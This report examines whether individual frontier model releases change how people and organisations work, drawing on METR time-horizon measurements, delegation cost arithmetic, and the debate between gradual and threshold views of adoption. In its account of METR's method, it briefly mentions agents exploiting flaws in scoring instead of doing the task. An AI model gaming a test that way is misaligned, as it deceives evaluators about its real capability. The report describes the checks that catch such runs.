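# Does a single frontier AI model release change how people and organisations work? Judging the size of a capability gain in practice

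## The question and the two answers to it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies build them. Each release, when a company opens a new model to users, comes with a table of scores on which the new model usually beats the old one. Close observers of the field disagree about whether people and organisations then work any differently. Some think practice changes slowly, across many releases, so no single release matters much. Others think it changes abruptly, when a model becomes good enough to finish some kind of task alone.

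One example is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. FrontierCode is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks used to compare models. Each task calls for a pull request (a proposed change) to a real open-source project, and the change counts if it is good enough for the project to merge (accept).

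The advertised gain is 16.7 percentage points, or 3.6 points for a team that already uses Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model that scored 45.5%. The gain also depends heavily on the test. In the same table, Fable 5.2 gains 4.6 points over Fable 5.1 on an office-work benchmark and 37.3 points on a simulated robotics benchmark.

Someone who runs a software team could decide very little from this. They would want to know what a finished task costs, and here the price per token is misleading (a token is a fragment of text, the unit in which companies bill for models). Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but it can cost more per task. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives figures for FrontierCode from Anthropic's technical report. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at its "High" effort setting, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 a task at its top setting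 for nearly the same score. Fable 5.2 at its own top setting cost $44.70 a task and did worse than at the setting below. Franzen suggests that teams also measure how long a change takes to get through review and how often a person has to step in and redirect the agent. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, such as a browser or a command line, and can carry out many steps without a person prompting each one.

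The manager would also want to know how uncertain the numbers are. Anthropic's table gives single figures without confidence intervals, which are the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data (at 95%, by convention). Such ranges can be very wide. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound of 5.3 hours is the same as METR's central estimate for the previous model.

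Anthropic itself recommends that most customers start with Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and office work. A week after the new model's release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came to much the same view in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). He found the new model not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

### What "changing practice" can mean

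People who argue about whether a release "changed how we work" often have different changes in mind. There are at least five.

1. People switch models. In November 2025 the supposedly best model changed five times, passing between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by the count of the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. "Best" depended mostly on vibes, Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, admits.
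2. People hand over different tasks. Handing over means giving an agent a whole task and checking only the result. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent set up a language model on a local machine from start to finish. The agent configured the access keys, downloaded and tested the model, built a server and a user interface, and wrote a report at the end. Karpathy barely intervened.
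3. A team reorganises its workflow. Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project. Planner agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and at the end of each cycle a judge agent decided whether the project was complete. The agents wrote over a million lines of code, Willison relates. It was an experiment, and a long way from how most teams operate.
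4. A firm changes its staffing or its products. GitLab, which sells a platform for software development, announced a workforce reduction in May 2026 and plans to leave up to 30% of the countries where it has small teams. The company tied the decisions to the "agentic era", as Willison (2026) noted at the time. That is an employer's own account of its cuts, and it does not show how many of them the company would have made anyway.
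5. National figures move, such as output, productivity or employment. This is rare for any technology. The Industrial Revolution did it and the internet barely did, according to *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

A release can bring about the first of these changes without any of the others. An engineer who picks Fable 5.2 from a menu instead of Opus 5.5, then asks it for the same small bug fixes as the day before, has only switched models. Switching takes seconds, while redesigning a review process takes at least weeks and requires other people's agreement. A chart showing many users switching to a new model is therefore weak evidence of any deeper change.

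The deeper changes can also come without a release. The essay *Are we in a coding overhang?* gives a small example. When a user tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to implement something and then asks it to review its own work, the same model produces noticeably better output.

### The gradual view

Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the idea that practice changes slowly, base their argument on the number of steps between a model and its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the path into four stages: new methods and capabilities, then products, then early adoption, then adaptation. A better model advances only the first stage. Somebody still has to build a useful product on it, users have to learn what it is good for, and organisations have to change their structures and sometimes the law, which often takes collective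 action. Each stage separately limits how quickly practice can change. They point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of not modernising.

This view is compatible with rapid progress in AI, though it is easy to mistake for scepticism. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They were puzzled when readers came round to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They wrote that one product update should not change anyone's opinion that much, and that a breakthrough the next day should not change it back.

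The release of GPT-5 also supports their view. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for nearly a year, but hardly anyone used them. GPT-5 introduced an automatic switch that chose the model for the user, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. A product feature released on the same day as the model changed people's behaviour, rather than a new capability.

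The harder question is how fast the later stages can go, which Narayanan and Cotra debate in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan accepts that AI systems can learn to handle the unusual cases that make them fail in real work, but says that they will often have to learn this by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this determines the pace. Cotra asks what happens if more capable models can apply what they learned in fields where data is easy to collect. If they do this well enough, much of the slow local learning becomes unnecessary, and a better model would speed up the later stages as well as the first. The gradual view depends on models mostly not being able to do this.

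Some people who rate current models very highly also conclude that work will change gradually. *Are we in a coding overhang?*, written by a heavy user of coding agents, argues that people get far less out of them than they could. It suggests that the larger bottleneck may be organisational, because nobody designed today's standard workflows with agents in mind. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) expects economic impact to trail capability by years because of data access, permissions, regulation and inertia.

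### The threshold view

The opposing case comes mostly from working programmers and rests on their experience in the winter of 2025–26. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and OpenAI released new models in the GPT-5 series at about the same time. In a note of 4 January, Willison (2026) called this an inflection point, at which a small improvement took models across an "invisible capability line". By late February Karpathy was saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said explicitly that the change had not been gradual.

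This answer does not depend on a big jump in the scores. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) grants that the November models were incremental improvements, as new models usually are, but argues that usefulness does not rise in step with capability. He gives an example in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). Claude Code had been available for nine months before Opus 4.5, but he had not made it his everyday tool because he had to correct it so often that he could not tell whether it saved him time. With Opus 4.5, the first result was generally right. It makes sense to hand over almost nothing until checking and correcting the agent takes clearly less effort than doing the work, and then to hand over the whole task. A few points of reliability around that threshold can therefore matter more than twenty points elsewhere. On this view, most releases do change very little,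 but that does not mean none of them can change much.

Others tell similar stories. *November Inflection* (2026), on the website of the software author Martin Fowler, quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. He did not realise at the time that they would be his last. He has shipped plenty of code since, all written by agents under his direction. Willison (2026) recounts how Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, began by using them for simple programs that collect data about YouTube videos and worked up to a port of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library.

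These witnesses are credible about their own work, but they are enthusiasts or experts, nearly all programmers, looking back, and none of them timed anything. They also differ slightly on the date and the model. Willison pairs Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 in his January note but names GPT-5.1 in later posts, and Karpathy says December. These differences matter little to the claim that agents became reliable over one winter, but they make it harder to credit a particular release.

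The software developer Andrew O'Shei takes a stricter version of this view in *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture* (2026), a reply to Willison's count of three inflection points within a year. O'Shei argues that a real inflection point forces teams to change how they design software, for instance because a capability has become dependable enough that they can delete the code they wrote to guard against its failures. To identify one, he would look for the failures that "quietly stopped happening". He argues that inflection points are rare because tooling, testing and governance must mature too, and that a team that treats every new model as an inflection point will be constantly rewriting its systems.

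To some extent the two camps are describing different changes, so both can be right. Narayanan and Kapoor write about change across the economy over decades, while Karpathy writes about two months of change in programming, especially in the tasks that he and people like him delegate. Narayanan and Kapoor even plan to turn their benchmarking project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into a system that warns when agents cross capability thresholds, which they regard as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. The remaining disagreement is over whether teams and firms follow early adopters within months of agents crossing a threshold, or whether learning and reorganising take so long that the release that started the change no longer stands out.

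### Why one release is hard to isolate

If a team works differently a month after a release, the model is only one of the things that changed. With Fable 5.2, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) also announced output up to 30% faster, price cuts from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, and an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) lists a further cut, from $0.25 to $0.20 per million tokens, for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and uses again.

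Long-running agents constantly reread the same material, so the price of cached input matters to what they cost to run. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the base price the same, cut the cost of cached input by 75%, and introduced new safeguards for business customers in the same announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this combination could become the new pattern for releases. A firm that began to hand over longer tasks that month might have done so because the model was better, because long runs had become cheaper, or because its security department had finally approved it.

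Usage limits also make a capability gain harder to judge, because subscribers have a quota and a model that uses it up by noon will not become anyone's main tool, however high its scores. The surrounding product matters at least as much. *November Inflection* credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness", the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. Anthropic also routes many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, so a security team that adopts Fable 5.2 will often get answers from a weaker model than a web design team would.

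Early reports also depend on who tries a model first. An engineer at the software company Vercel told Anthropic that with Fable 5.2 he got projects finished and approved in a few days, after his team had spent weeks pushing them along with other models. Anthropic chose this testimonial for its launch, and it describes projects on which other models had been slow. Later users bring ordinary work, less patience and less skill with agents, so they will probably see a smaller gain. Time to experiment also matters. Willison and *November Inflection* both mention the holidays of December 2025, when people usually too busy to try new tools had a couple of weeks to do so. Willison was using the tools for his actual work by January. The holidays may partly explain when practice changed.

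Releases also come close together. Segreto counted the flagship models of seven companies and found that the average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023 and 8 days in the first half of 2026. Part of the drop is due to more companies releasing models, though the gap for Anthropic alone had also fallen to 29 days. At the 2026 rate, if a team compares the four weeks before a release with the four weeks after it, about seven frontier models come out in that period.

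This report first explains how task length is measured and why a longer task length might matter. It then covers, in order, the 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, software development since late 2025, experiments that gave many models the same work, AI research inside Anthropic, and figures for companies and whole countries.

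## What a six-hour time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how long a task an AI agent can finish. It is the task length, in skilled human working time, at which a model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a six-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person six hours. People often describe this as the model being able to work alone for six hours, but the six hours are the person's working time.

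### How METR gets the number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which uses 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics processor, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up without losing any features.

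METR then paid skilled people to do the tasks and timed them. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks without usable times, now 29% of the total, METR relied on an expert's estimate.

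Next, an agent attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR now launches six, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program marks each run as a pass or fail, and people check suspicious runs in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. It is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, and its formula is

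p = 1 / (1 + (H/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, H is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the value of H at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and b separately for each model. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for H gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/b).

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model with a six-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of 72 minutes. Its chance of success under the formula is then 89% on a half-hour task, 64% on a three-hour task and 36% on a twelve-hour task. The chance falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the model fails fairly often on tasks much shorter than six hours and finishes some that are much longer.

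A 50% success rate mostly reflects consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others, rather than even odds on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across METR's data. All of a model's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Running an agent again on a task it has failed will therefore often not help.

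Failed runs also give some idea of why later models have longer horizons. Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures. o1 did this in only 2, and its most common fault was giving up too early. Long tasks offer more chances to go wrong, so much of the gain comes from noticing mistakes and recovering from them.

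A time horizon describes a model together with its harness. When METR moved to new testing software in January 2026, it compared five models on the same tasks in both systems, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse in the new one. An evaluation also typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases, so a team that has to decide on launch day will rarely have a time horizon for the new model.

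### Six hours of whose time?

The six hours refer to how long the tasks take a person. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a person would write in stages. METR does not report how long its agents run, since that depends heavily on which provider hosts the model. A long run also isn't evidence of a long horizon. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Similarly, an agent that works through a list of small bug fixes all night is still doing short tasks. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only if you know what came before.

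The people METR timed were also new to the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor who knows the field but not the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real issues from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. At that ratio, a maintainer would need 20 to 72 minutes for a task that takes a contractor six hours. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A manager who takes "six hours" to mean most of a senior engineer's working day is therefore probably overestimating the agent by a wide margin, at least on code that the engineer knows well.

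### From five minutes to a working week

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of many models (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The table shows some of these figures and the later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from the previous section.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
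| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |

Only the last row includes a correction METR made in March 2026. METR's fitting procedure had contained a term that made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the strongest models' 50% horizons. Removing the term cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Just after the correction, Planned Obsolescence put Opus 4.5 at about five hours.

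METR's central estimate for the best model therefore passed six hours between November 2025 and February 2026, the winter in which Willison and Karpathy say that coding agents began to work. The measurements are too imprecise to establish six hours as the threshold for that change, since six hours lies inside the intervals of GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

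The intervals are so wide because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents new METR measurements, which add more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. The human times for the added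 tasks are estimates, so "a week" is less precise than the hour or two that METR measured in 2025.

The first study found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and the pace has since picked up. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR calculated a doubling time of 165 days with the old set of tasks and 131 days with the enlarged set. Switching to the enlarged set raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed.

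Even so, the growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the growth rate.

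### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also includes tasks that software cannot grade. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

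Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated Opus 5.5 and other newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's standard and still be of no use to its staff. Faisal, more harshly, says no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work. By either account, models are much weaker at this work than one would expect from a time horizon of a working week.

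One likely reason is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, works well when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is hard to define or takes a long time to show, as with choosing a research direction. METR's older tasks all had automatic scoring, so they resemble the work models practise most. In his January METR note, Kwa argued that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training. It is therefore hard for METR to build a gradable test that does not overstate the models' abilities, because its tasks would have to be more realistic than those AI companies make for training.

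OpenAI reported the same gap in the week of METR's update, finding that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. But the METR-style horizons in this comparison were extrapolated from an index of other benchmarks, not measured by METR, so the factor of 33 deserves little weight. The direction of the difference is more credible, since OpenAI reports it about its own models.

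### How large is a jump?

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the two steps were equally hard for AI models. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, mainly from which models had solved it. They then let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight line on the logarithmic scale.

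On Nguyen and Fithian's curve, difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range the curve was close to straight. A typical 25-minute task was therefore hardly harder for a model than a typical 3-minute one, and a small improvement was enough to move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 25. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger improvement. The curve also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures, although for most individual models the advantage was too small to be certain.

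This makes much less difference to the newest models in their data. The estimates that changed most were for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. It is still reasonable to treat one doubling as roughly as hard as the next from half an hour to about a day. Nobody knows whether that holds beyond a day, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could include another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. The move from a day to a week in METR's November figures could therefore be a larger or smaller achievement than the earlier move from two hours to a day.

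They also left out human time and plotted each model's overall ability on METR's tasks. After rescaling, the points were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' ability, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

Lewis (2026) is more sceptical. In *General capability*, he argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. If he is right, there is no general answer to whether a release was a big leap, though we can still answer narrower questions, such as how much more often a new model will finish a certain kind of task.

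If the successor to the model with the six-hour horizon had a twelve-hour horizon and an equally steep curve, its success rate on six-hour tasks would be 64%, up from 50%. If its horizon were only 20% longer, the rate would be 54%. The average release lengthens the horizon by about 20% if horizons double every 3.6 months and a company releases a flagship model every 29 days, as Anthropic did in early 2026.

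METR's method cannot reliably detect a gain of that size. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because a task unusually hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Even so, Kwa (writing for METR) thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The time horizon works well for measuring a year of progress but poorly for measuring most single releases.

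Opus 4.6 looked like an exception, as METR's estimate more than doubled within one release. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry examined how much of the 12 hours depended on particular tasks and assumptions. When he removed the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. A handful of machine-learning research problems accounted for almost all of the drop. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. But if four tasks can make the difference between a modest advance and a dramatic one, the size of the jump depends a good deal on which tasks METR happened to include.

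Barry also found that better performance can produce a shorter horizon. When he altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. If a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the fitted curve slopes more gently and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon.

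Errors in the human times also affect the time horizon. Barry estimates that four out of five individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that METR's guesses are a little less accurate. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the best models' horizons. Correcting for this might shorten those horizons by 30%, though Barry could not rule out a correction of zero or of 60%. ErnestScribbler found a bias in the opposite direction, because METR leaves out people's failed attempts. Counting them would make horizons 28% to 47% longer.

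### Other kinds of work

The same model can have very different horizons in different fields. In follow-up work, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. At that ratio, six hours would become four to nine minutes. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. An office manager therefore cannot apply a horizon measured on code to invoices or travel bookings.

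In some fields, the time a task takes a human may predict AI success too weakly for a time horizon to be informative. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with how often the models succeeded, although price should be a decent guide to the hours it takes. Nguyen and Fithian note that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found only a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

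Real work also tends to be messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Performance on both improved at a similar rate, however, which suggests that messiness delays progress but does not stop it. In later work, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Relying on those tests is a serious limitation for a software team, because a change can pass them all and still be one that no maintainer would merge.

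Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Taken literally, the formula gives the example model a 98% horizon of about four minutes, but that figure is unreliable because METR has far too few tasks to fit the top of the curve. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty.

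According to Kwa, METR's tasks also involve no back-and-forth with a person. The horizon leaves out the time someone spends writing instructions, waiting, and checking and repairing the result. Kwa says in his METR note that this time has to be measured before anyone can convert a horizon into a gain in speed, and he suggests using screen recordings or coding-tool logs to measure it.

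## When a longer time horizon changes who does the work

Suppose a team had made such recordings and knew how long its people spend briefing an agent and checking its work. Whether to hand a task over is then a sum in hours. The worker can do the task in H hours, or spend B hours briefing an agent and C hours checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the worker has to do the task after all. There is also a chance m that nobody notices the failure in time, which costs a further L hours. On average, handing over costs

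B + C + (1 − p)(H + mL)

and it saves time if this comes to less than H, that is, if

p > 1 − (H − B − C)/(H + mL)

In an invented example, a worker can do a task in six hours or hand it to an agent, which takes 15 minutes of briefing and 1.2 hours of checking. One failure in ten gets past the check and causes a loss of 40 hours. Briefing and checking take 1.45 hours whether or not the agent succeeds. Each failure adds 10 hours on average, six to redo the work and four for the one-in-ten chance of losing 40. Handing over the task therefore saves time only if the agent succeeds more than about 55% of the time. This assumes that the worker makes no mistakes and has something useful to do while the agent runs.

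METR's curve converts that success rate into a time horizon. If the 80% horizon is again a fifth of the 50% horizon, in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, b is about 0.86, which gives these results for the six-hour task:

| 50% horizon | Chance of success | Average cost of handing over | Saving if the worker picks the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h | 36% | 7.90 h | none |
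| 6 h | 50% | 6.45 h | none |
| 7.4 h | 55% | 6.00 h | none |
| 12 h | 64% | 5.00 h | 1.00 h |
| 24 h | 77% | 3.78 h | 2.22 h |
| Agent never fails | 100% | 1.45 h | 4.55 h |

This worker switches at a horizon of about 7.4 hours, so a model with a six-hour horizon is not quite good enough for their six-hour task.

### Six hours is special only at particular costs

The threshold moves a long way when the costs change, even though the task still takes six hours on average and the curve stays the same.

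| Change to the example | Success rate needed | 50% horizon needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 7.4 h |
| The worker notices every failure | 24% | 1.6 h |
| Checking takes 20 minutes | 46% | 4.9 h |
| Checking takes 3 hours | 73% | 18 h |
| The tasks that fail take 8 hours to redo | 62% | 11 h |
| An unnoticed failure costs 400 hours | 90% | 78 h |

The eight-hour redo is a realistic worry because agents tend to fail on the harder tasks. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, warns that you can't tell from a success rate on routine cases whether the remaining cases take more work than average.

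The 78-hour figure in the last row is very uncertain because it depends on the top of the curve, where METR has little data. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a simpler curve, where an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success. This curve barely changes the threshold in the original example, from 7.4 hours to 6.9, but it reduces the 78 hours to 40.

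Ord has since dropped the idea of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. A value of 1 would mean a constant rate, and anything lower means a falling one. Hamilton's estimates of this parameter cluster around 0.6, which turns the 78 hours into 141. METR's curve and the Weibull fit the data about equally well, so a horizon is little help in deciding when to hand over work in which a hidden mistake would do serious damage.

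Whether delegating saves time also depends on the worker. The maintainers in METR's comparison would need at most 72 minutes for a task that takes a contractor six hours. That is less time than the example allows for briefing and checking. Unless the maintainers also brief and check faster, delegating the task would take them longer than doing it themselves, however good the model is.

Checking time should also fall as models improve. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error shrinks exponentially with time. In its example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if missed. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. While the error rate is well above that level, each tenfold fall saves about 11.5 minutes of checking. The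 number of missed errors stays the same, because people who trust a better model rationally check it less.

A second threshold is an error rate of 0.85%, below which the worker should stop checking drafts altogether. To be 95% confident that a new model has crossed it, a team would have to check 352 drafts of that kind of work and find no errors, so it cannot know this on launch day.

### A jump in behaviour without a jump in value

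Suppose a release lengthens the horizon from seven hours to eight. At seven hours, handing over a task takes the worker in the first example 6.1 hours on average, so they do every such task by hand. At eight, it takes them 5.8 hours, so they hand over every one. Their working day changes completely, but they save only about ten minutes per task.

The saving is small because the threshold is the point at which the two options take the same amount of time. Beyond it, the saving grows smoothly, and the horizon has to double from 7.4 hours to about 15 before the saving reaches 1.4 hours a task. A survey that asked people whether they had changed how they work would therefore show a large effect from the release, even though they had saved almost no time.

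Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that such switches do not depend on the particular numbers. If the benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, it is best to delegate either none of the tasks or all of them. A tiny change in the worker's or the AI's ability can therefore move someone from doing the work to delegating it with checks, or from delegating with checks to delegating without them.

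Lijo observed a switch of this kind in an experiment with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs. The reviewer was told how often the drafts were wrong, that a full check took 27 minutes, and that a missed error wasted ten hours. A full check therefore saved time on average only when the error rate was above 4.5%. At a rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. Skipping the check at 5% wasted 30 minutes on average, against the 27 minutes a check took, so the reviewer was changing its behaviour where the choice made very little difference. It was following the times given in its prompt, though, and people may be less consistent.

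OpenAI's calculations for real professional work show a similar pattern. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of tasks, such as preparing legal documents and sales forecasts, from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the expert redoes every task on which graders did not prefer the model's version to a human's, using the model saves time once graders prefer its version on about 27% of tasks.

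| Model | Win rate | Expert's speed with the model, relative to working alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 |

With o4-mini, trying the model first became better than working alone, with a gain of 2%. The models took between a 327th and a 90th of the expert's time, so nearly all the time went into reviewing and redoing their work. The assumption of a full redo is harsh, since other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing attempts "acceptable but subpar". Lijo calculates that GPT-5's figure of 1.12 would be 3.56 if failed drafts took no time to fix. However, the figures leave out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, which made up roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures.

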